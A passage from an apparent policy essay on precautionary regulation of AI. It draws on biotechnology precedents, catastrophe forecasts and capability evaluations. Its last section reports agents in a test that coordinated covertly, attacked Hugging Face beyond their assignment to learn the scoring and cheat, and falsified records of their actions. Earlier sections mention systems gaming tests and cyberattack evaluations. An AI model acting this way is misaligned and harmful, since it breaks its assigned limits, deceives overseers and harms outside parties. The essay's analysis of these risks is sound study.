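An estimate of 1 percent easily justifies incident reporting and is roughly at the threshold for a three-month review. The last column matters because a measure can be better than nothing and still be worse than a lighter one. If the probability of disaster is 2.5 percent, the one-year review is better than doing nothing. But its extra nine months lead to another 15,000 deaths and prevent only 12,500 on average, so the three-month review is better.

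These standards still fall as the disaster gets more severe. If it would kill a billion people, every threshold falls to a hundredth of its value, and the ban needs a probability of only 0.25 percent. The counsel could fairly object that nobody has tried a thirty-year ban on AI, so the estimate of its cost may be badly wrong. If the ban might cost ten times as much as its supporters think, he could ask them to meet the 2.5 percent threshold for that higher cost. He would have much less reason to ask for such a margin for an agency rule requiring companies to report incidents.

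Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend a similar division. They want governments to start building the ability to regulate advanced AI now, through reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and the capacity to test systems before release. Heavier regulation would wait until it was clearly needed. They expect taxpayers to bear the cost of these early steps and the burden on companies to be negligible. But they also write that if AI may soon transform society, virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even marginally is worth its cost. Someone who thought a thirty-year ban would improve the odds could use the same argument to defend it. Winter and Bullock avoid that conclusion because they also assume that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it.

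Kapoor and Narayanan would begin with measures that help wherever the danger comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids. They note that people on both sides of the debate already support requirements for transparency and auditing.

Graduated standards work only if the agency has time to move from one measure to the next. If the company could lose control of its system with little warning, proof strong enough for a drastic measure might come too late. The agency could partly solve this by deciding in advance which findings would justify a heavier measure. For example, its rule could set a three-month review that extends to a year if the system tries to evade its operators during testing, with a right of appeal to a court. The counsel would then get the test he asked for, and the head of licensing would not need to seek a new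 law after the system failed it.

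## What biotechnology shows

Biologists tried a graduated scheme of this kind in 1975, when they knew very little about the danger. They could act early because they were restricting their own work, and they relaxed the rules once they had learned more. Later disputes over modified crops and dangerous viruses went less smoothly. Since 2024, biologists have been asking one another not to make a kind of organism that doesn't exist yet.

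### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing *recombinant DNA*. They often grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some of them feared that a harmless bacterium might escape from a laboratory with new genes that made it resist antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer.

In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until a conference could discuss the danger. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria drug resistance that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The committee could not enforce its request, but every laboratory complied, according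 to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), a retrospective by two of the conference's organisers.

The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg and Singer admit that the participants had little data on which to base a defensible judgment. James Watson, who had signed the request for a pause, now wanted to end it without strict rules, while other scientists thought ending it at all was reckless. Most of those present voted to resume the research with safeguards.

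The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible, and set out four levels. For the safest experiments, laboratory coats and a ban on eating were nearly enough, while the riskiest required air locks, showers and filtered air. Scientists would also use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, after testing them to confirm this. Some experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, had to wait. The organisers described all these classifications as provisional and expected to revise them upward or downward.

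At first, anyone who wanted to do an experiment had to provide the containment, even if nobody had proved that the experiment was dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how quickly NIH loosened them. In January 1978, virologists meeting at Ascot, in England, concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. NIH adopted most of their recommendations that December, and suggested in its new guidelines that the burden of proof should move to anyone who wanted special precautions. European biologists then tested some recombinant DNA containing the genes of a mouse virus, and found that none of it was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. A new European laboratory in Heidelberg had built rooms with the highest level of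 containment, but by November 1980 no scientist had asked to use them at that level.

Scientists also had self-interested reasons to relax the rules, since many of the people who assessed the danger wanted to do the experiments being regulated. Europeans told NIH that they were already doing experiments that American rules held up. They later opposed stricter rules in Europe because these would put their own biologists at a disadvantage.

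Even so, they seem to have been right. In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had been done with no documented harm to public health. Containment might explain the good record of the first few years, but not the later one, because by then most experiments were unregulated and schools were teaching them.

The alarm of 1974 was therefore largely false, but even a small chance of an epidemic could justify the pause, because it lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. The guidelines that followed were more burdensome, but NIH could change them without going to Congress. Berg and Singer count the absence of restrictive national legislation among the benefits of acting early, and complain that regulators elsewhere often keep strict rules after learning that a risk is minimal.

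### Genetically modified crops

Modified crops raised a different problem, because farmers plant them in the open. Critics feared that the plants would spread their new genes to wild relatives, or cause allergies or slow poisoning in people who ate them. When the first modified crops reached the market in the 1990s, the evidence on these risks came mostly from laboratory studies and field trials.

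The US government decided in 1986 that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate biotechnology. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration left companies responsible for the safety of food from modified plants and invited them to consult it before selling. The European Union required a company to submit a risk assessment and obtain authorisation before selling such food. If the evidence was inconclusive, the company could usually sell the food in America but not in Europe.

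The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty adopted in 2000 that the United States never joined, brought the European approach into international trade. A country may refuse to import a living modified organism even if scientists are uncertain how much harm it might do. Unlike the Rio wording, the protocol's clause on uncertainty is not limited to serious or irreversible damage or to cost-effective measures. The importing country can also make the exporter carry out the risk assessment and pay for it.

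In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the EU had stopped approving new modified crops between 1999 and 2003 without announcing a ban, and that this had caused undue delay. Six member countries had also banned particular crops after the EU's scientific committees had assessed them favourably. WTO rules allow a provisional ban when there is too little scientific evidence for a proper risk assessment. The panel reasoned that there was enough evidence, because the committees had already carried out such assessments. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe, or whether the precautionary principle was part of international law. It also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol, which the complaining countries had not joined.

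The counsel could use this ruling if the agency's own scientists had tested the AI system and found no danger. But he would first have to show that their tests were good enough to count as a risk assessment, and the test that catches only 20 percent of dangerous systems would hardly qualify.

In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed about two decades of experience with genetically modified crops. It found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was more dangerous to health than other food, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. It also found that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a major problem for farmers, which is a real harm but far less severe than the collapse of an ecosystem.

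European law has since moved part of the way towards the American approach. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants made with newer gene-editing methods fell under the old rules for modified organisms. *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants* (Brunton, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved new rules for such plants on 17 June 2026. They entered into force on 16 July, with two years for implementation. The European Commission explains that some edited plants will count as conventional once officials have verified that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes this as a shift from regulating plants by how breeders made them to regulating them by their final genetic make-up. A company that wants the lighter treatment will have to show that its plant qualifies,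 rather than prove the plant safe. NIH loosened its guidelines in less than three years, while the main European law on modified organisms dates from 2001.

### The ruin argument

A good safety record might not be enough if the feared harm is total. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that genetically modified crops should face severe limits unless their backers can show with near-certainty that they are safe. They reserve this demand for risks of *ruin*, a loss from which a whole system cannot recover, as when a gambler loses his last dollar and can't go on playing. They think modified crops carry this risk because the plants crossbreed with wild ones and enter food eaten all over the world, whereas an accident from a small amount of nuclear power would stay local.

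If each exposure to a risk has a probability p of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent, then the chance of ruin at some point in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Taleb and colleagues use the example of a risk of one in ten thousand.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin at some point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Each risk of ruin looks reasonable on its own, but a society that keeps accepting such risks will almost certainly be ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even the smallest chance of it.

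The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the risk stays roughly the same each time. If every new crop were half as risky as the one before, the total risk could never exceed 2 in 10,000. The total is also limited if the 1 in 10,000 figure depends on modified crops being able to cause ruin at all. Suppose scientists are 99 percent sure that they cannot, and think that if this is wrong, each new crop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. The first crop then carries a risk of one in a million, and the total can never exceed 1 percent, however many crops farmers plant. A 1 percent chance of ruin would still be terrible, but ruin would be far from inevitable.

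Taleb and colleagues argue more convincingly that a run of harmless crops proves little, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't make the game safe. In this example, a record of a thousand crops without harm would be about 90 percent as likely if the crops were dangerous as if they were safe. That is a Bayes factor of about 0.9, so the record would hardly reduce the odds of danger.

The premise of infinite harm is much weaker. In The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), the neurologist Steven Novella imagines a fusion experiment that would give the world cheap, clean energy but has a one in a trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth, and he says he would go ahead. Refusing might also carry some minute chance of ruin, through climate change for instance, and if both options have infinite expected harm, the calculation can't rank them.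 Taleb and colleagues narrow this problem but don't remove it when they restrict the principle to threats that can spread through a whole system and warn that measures to prevent one such threat may create another.

The biological objections seem to me stronger than the mathematical ones, since the formula is irrelevant if p is zero. Wayne Parrott, a crop geneticist, points out on his Parrott Lab page that no plant species grows everywhere. Breeders must fit each variety to the local temperature, soil and day length, which requires changing many genes. He knows of no way for genes to move between crops on the scale a global collapse would require, and sees no reason why a conventionally bred plant would be less likely than a modified one to cause such a collapse. Novella adds that invasive species, which he considers far riskier than modified crops, damage ecosystems without destroying them.

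Taleb and colleagues reply that someone who analyses roulette needs to understand probability, not carpentry. But their formula applies only if the wheel has a losing slot, and someone has to inspect the wheel to find out. They also leave out the benefits people lose while waiting for near-certainty.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice has become the standard example of those losses. Its makers added genes that let the grain produce a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Scientists announced the rice in 2000, and opponents of modified crops campaigned against it.

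In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. A life-year is one year of healthy life, so a child's death means the loss of many life-years. They also calculated that, if the Indian government was weighing costs against benefits, it must have thought approval carried extra costs of at least $199 million a year. They took this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

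Their estimate treats the rice as ready for farmers from the early 2000s, but the first version produced little beta-carotene, and a much better one appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders in the Philippines were still struggling to make the rice yield as much as local varieties, and found little support for the claim that activists had delayed it. If they are right, strict regulation caused only part of the delay. But even a tenth of the estimated loss would be 140,000 life-years, which is too much to leave out of a calculation.

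Taleb and colleagues refuse to count the nutritional benefit of genetically modified crops. They compare citing hunger as a reason to grow the crops with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and say that ordinary vitamin supplements could do the same job. Supplements do help, but whether they could replace the crops depends on how many children they would have missed. The most troubling consequence of the argument is that this number makes no difference if ruin is infinitely bad.

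The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in 2021. In 2024, more than twenty years after the rice was invented, the country's Court of Appeals put the burden of proof back on the rice's backers by revoking the permit until they proved it safe.

### Gain-of-function research

A *gain-of-function* experiment gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of the controversy is about experiments that could make a virus more dangerous to people. In 2011, two NIH-funded teams altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the natural virus rarely spread between people. Supporters wanted to learn which mutations to watch for and to prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that an accident would start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent.

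The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes a pause in funding for selected experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The White House imposed the pause in October 2014, after several unrelated accidents in government laboratories. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals case by case.

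Experts gave very different estimates of the risk. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each year of this work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 experiments, started from the same data but allowed for his own laboratory's special precautions. He calculated that an accident there would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years.

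The expected harm depends almost entirely on which estimate is used. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability and lowest death toll give an average of 200 deaths per laboratory each year, and their highest figures give 1.4 million. (The range usually quoted begins at 2,000 because it combines the lower toll with the higher probability.) So even on the lowest figures, to justify the risk, the research would have to save over 200 more lives a year per laboratory than safer methods could. Fouchier's estimate of the probability is so low that a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only 0.04 deaths a year to the average.

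The objection that Ord and colleagues raised about the Large Hadron Collider also applies to Fouchier's figure. Suppose his argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest probability is correct. The risk is then about one in ten million a year, or 3,300 times his estimate.

Small risks also add up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each ran the risk Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate, the total chance of a pandemic over ten years would be between 1.4 and 13 percent. The formula from the ruin argument is useful here because laboratories repeat similar work and have accidents, such as those that infected people with the SARS virus in Singapore,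 Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

Better records of accidents would narrow the range, but nobody keeps them all in one place. The Congressional Research Service notes that different funders require different reports, and that some incidents never become known outside the institution where they happened. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how severe an escaped virus could be, but it did not establish how likely an escape is. In 2024 the majority on a US House subcommittee concluded that the virus had probably come from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority thought that a natural origin was also plausible.

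In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave his science office 120 days to write a new policy. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that the public could now refuse to take the risk, according to Reason (2025). Reason reported that September that the deadline had passed without a policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

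The U.S. government's policy on high-risk life sciences research bans federal funding for work that is likely enough to make a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread or resist vaccines, if the result could seriously harm society. An independent panel must review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and those who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that potentially dangerous projects would stay paused until NIH had written its own detailed rules.

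The policy sets an explicit standard of proof. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if it is "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This protects scientists from far-fetched objections. But the test concerns the change in the organism, and the required likelihood does not fall when the organism is deadlier. The policy would therefore require review of an experiment with a fair chance of producing a virus that would overwhelm hospitals, but could exempt one that was highly unlikely to produce a virus capable of killing a billion people. The head of licensing would want the threshold to fall as the possible death toll rose.

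Some experts object to the policy for the opposite reason. One told Infection Control Today (2026) that existing safeguards support safe science, and asked what gap another committee would fill. The policy also leaves two large gaps. It only encourages laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures, though by one estimate a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. It also generally permits scientists to design a dangerous agent on a computer as long as they don't make it, while a White House group monitors what AI adds to such work.

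### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A *mirror bacterium*, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, more than thirty scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without being detected in time. Few natural predators could digest it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes the scientists' recommendation that mirror organisms should not be created "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance". The signatories included two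 Nobel laureates and several researchers who had been trying to make such organisms.

This recommendation puts the whole burden of proof on anyone who wants to make a mirror organism, and it sets a high standard. The evidence of danger consists of a mechanism and some related findings. For instance, BBC Science Focus reports that mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune response. Scientists can test more of the argument by studying mirror molecules, without building a whole organism. But they could not fully test how a mirror bacterium would behave in the wild without releasing one, so the recommendation may amount to a permanent ban.

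Even the counsel might accept that, because a ban would sacrifice so little. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds no practical benefit in making a complete mirror organism. If giving up the idea led to 100 deaths, a generous estimate, and a release would kill a billion people, the action threshold would be a probability of one in ten million. The case for a ban does not extend to individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and cannot reproduce.

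Scientists have since met in several countries to discuss the warning, and the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one of these workshops. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to create mirror life was growing, because laboratories had already built several of the necessary parts. The US policy of July 2026 counts making mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so no American laboratory can use federal money to do it. The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and if everyone follows their advice, nobody will learn whether the fear was justified.

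### How far the comparison with AI holds

Matching containment to risk carries over fairly well to AI. A company can test a new system on isolated computers, give it internet access only after it passes, and tighten the controls as its abilities grow. It should also test the controls themselves, as the scientists at Asilomar required for their weakened bacteria. The comparison becomes weaker once a system can look for ways around its controls. A weakened bacterium might mutate, but it can't recognize a test and behave well to pass it, as an AI system might.

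Biologists could rely for years on the finding that a laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless, but studies of AI soon go out of date. The ruin argument also applies somewhat better to AI than to crops, because there is less reason to expect the risk to fall from one release to the next when each system is more capable than the last. NIH could relax its guidelines steadily after 1976, whereas an AI agency might have to tighten its own even after years of good results.

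Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, just as nobody can collect all the pollen from a modified plant. A model kept on the company's own machines is more like an organism in a laboratory, as long as nobody steals the model.

The number of people who would have to cooperate is a harder problem. In 1974, relatively few laboratories could do the experiments that worried Berg. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* assumes that any actor, not just a rival state, could create the danger. It rejects secrecy as unworkable and recommends that the United States work with China in particular. The same reasoning applies to AI, where developers in several countries train advanced systems and many more people can modify published ones. An agreement on mirror life would have the advantage that no one would gain much by breaking it.

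Asilomar had that advantage because recombinant DNA had no commercial value yet. The scientists there expected practical uses but did not have any, so no company lost sales during the pause. AI systems already earn companies large sums, and hospitals and other businesses depend on them. A long halt would therefore meet far more resistance, some of it justified, because the public would lose real benefits. Golden Rice is a closer comparison here than Asilomar, although its inventors were not trying to protect an existing business.

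Scientists could also pause recombinant DNA research because they shared a funder. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* notes that NIH paid for the vast majority of this work and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Private investors and company revenues fund most advanced AI, so no public body has similar leverage over its developers. When thousands of people signed an open letter in 2023 asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, none of the leading companies announced a pause. The researchers who gave up on mirror bacteria did so before anyone had a product to sell, and AI developers could most easily follow their example with a kind of system that nobody has built yet.

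## How strong the evidence of catastrophic AI risk is

The agency's two officials have argued as if the opinions of forty specialists were all the evidence they would ever get. The evidence on AI was roughly that limited in 2022, when the case that it could cause a catastrophe rested mainly on argument and forecasts. Since then, AI agents have broken into a real company's computers without anyone telling them to, and government testers have measured how well such agents can attack a guarded network. The counsel asked at the beginning for a test that bears on the danger. By December 2026 he has several, but they cover some steps towards a catastrophe much better than others.

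### What forecasters expect

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting political events, spent months trying to persuade one another and estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the results.

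| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for the source of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent, and neither moved far towards the other.

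Surveys of AI researchers give higher figures than the tournament did. Tokson cites one in which most experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. In the best-known such survey, which AI Impacts ran in 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put it that high, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer was 5 percent when the question was about AI causing such an outcome in any way, and 10 percent when it was about humans losing control of AI. The second figure should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years is more recent, but it is one person's opinion.

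Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it matters if policymakers believe the risk is 1 percent rather than 0.01 percent, since both sound small. It matters a great deal for drastic measures. The thirty-year ban in the earlier table led to 2 million deaths and removed 80 percent of the danger. If the danger is the death of all eight billion people, the ban's threshold is 2 million/(0.8 × 8 billion), or about 0.03 percent. With no lighter option available, a government should therefore impose the ban if it believes the risk is 1 percent, but not if it believes the risk is 0.01 percent.

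### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

The *inductive* way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. A car insurer looks at drivers of the same age in the same city, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by about 20 percent. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

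A *deductive* estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and know how impacts become rarer as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. AI researchers have nothing comparable. Some have assumed that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain, but even if that is right, it doesn't establish whether people could control the machine.

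That leaves *subjective* estimates, in which the forecaster gives no derivation and asks people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on elections would not make anyone believe her if she announced an alien landing. They add that a record can't show whether she overestimates very small risks, and they support this with a calculation.

Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G never goes below 1 percent, and so gives 1 percent to an event whose real chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F and G differ on only one event in a hundred. F's average score is better by roughly 0.01², or 0.0001, under the logarithmic scoring rule, and by roughly 0.01³, or 0.000001, under the Brier score, which measures squared errors. Chance makes the scores on individual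 events vary far more than that. For F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

Anyone can check G's 1 percent forecasts separately, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration. The calculation concerns overall scores, where millions of ordinary events would hide the error. If G's forecasts are accurate and it gives 1 percent to 300 unrelated events, about three of them should happen. The chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A few hundred rare events could therefore be enough to expose the exaggeration.

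Their objection about aliens still holds after this correction. Someone might be perfectly calibrated on volcanic eruptions and bank failures and still forecast AI very badly, and nobody can collect 300 resolved forecasts of human extinction.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose the higher end of her range, because it imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens.

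Not all the errors that people have been able to check are exaggerations. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, which does not suggest a general habit of exaggeration, though it doesn't show that they underestimated the danger.

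### Multiplying the steps

Tokson replies that experts do use past events, by dividing the disaster into steps. Someone has to develop AI that is more capable than people in general, the AI's goals have to diverge from human ones, and the result has to be human extinction. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly learned to delete the data instead, because that was quickest. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Tokson would estimate a probability for each step and multiply the probabilities.

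This makes the estimate easier to discuss but not much more precise. Suppose that reasonable people put the first step between 30 and 90 percent, the second between 5 and 50 percent if the first happens, and the third between 2 and 40 percent if both do. The product is then anywhere from 0.03 to 18 percent, about as wide a range as the tournament produced. The last step also has the weakest precedents. People have wiped out other animals, but those animals had no control over people comparable to the control people have over AI systems, which they design, test in advance and supply with electricity.

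Defenders of forecasting have a different reply, that critics make forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about probabilities without the numbers. Numbers make such claims easier to check. Suppose the counsel puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. He would raise that to 1 in 1,000 if an AI-assisted attack shut down a national power grid for a day, and he gives such an attack a 1 percent chance. Those last two figures imply a catastrophe risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times his original estimate. He would probably have missed the contradiction if he had called the catastrophe "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

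Changes in a forecast can also be useful. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that wars have many precedents and that troops on a border are visible. They accept forecasts of AI milestones for a similar reason, because events soon show who was right. Tokson's steps are more useful if each is treated in the same way, as a claim that tests and incidents can support or undermine.

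### What AI systems are able to do

Attacks on computer networks provide the clearest evidence of a dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

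OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the harder network in all twelve attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts it completed, and that an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is a poor explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's result, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would win all twelve attempts only about one time in twenty. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

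The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders may matter a lot, because in an earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same model passed every test of simulated network attack but only 52 percent of the tests of evading detection, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Its attacks also failed against fully hardened targets. Even so, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

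The evidence on biological weapons is weaker and older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the best AI models without safety filters, and half could use only the internet.

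Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps, but none of the differences in task completion was statistically significant across all participants. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

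So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only a 36 percent chance of getting a significant result, and so a 64 percent chance of missing the effect. If AI had no effect, they would have had at least a 95 percent chance of getting no significant result. The lack of a significant result therefore has a Bayes factor of about 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, which lowers the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by only a third. It is stronger evidence against a tripling, for which the Bayes factor is about 0.28.

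The trial also tested forecasters on a question close to the one the agency cares about. Biology experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them, which is the kind of error that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect in forecasts of extinction.

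Computer-based tests had made AI's help look much greater. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such tests from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Answering questions about a virus evidently takes different skills from keeping cells alive in a dish. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could do, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The agency would need a new trial before relying on their results for a system built at the end of 2026.

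### Attacks that nobody asked for

A model that can break into a network is dangerous in the hands of a criminal. People who worry about loss of control also care whether it will do so without being asked. Two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence of this tendency.

In the first, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, each agent meant to work alone. Errors in the test had made many of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what followed. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models,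 even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their assignment. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could cheat. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always on a small scale.

METR's evidence is unusually direct because the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. But the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. The data was also missing a small fraction of the agents' activity. METR admits that it chose some of its wording partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in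 *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

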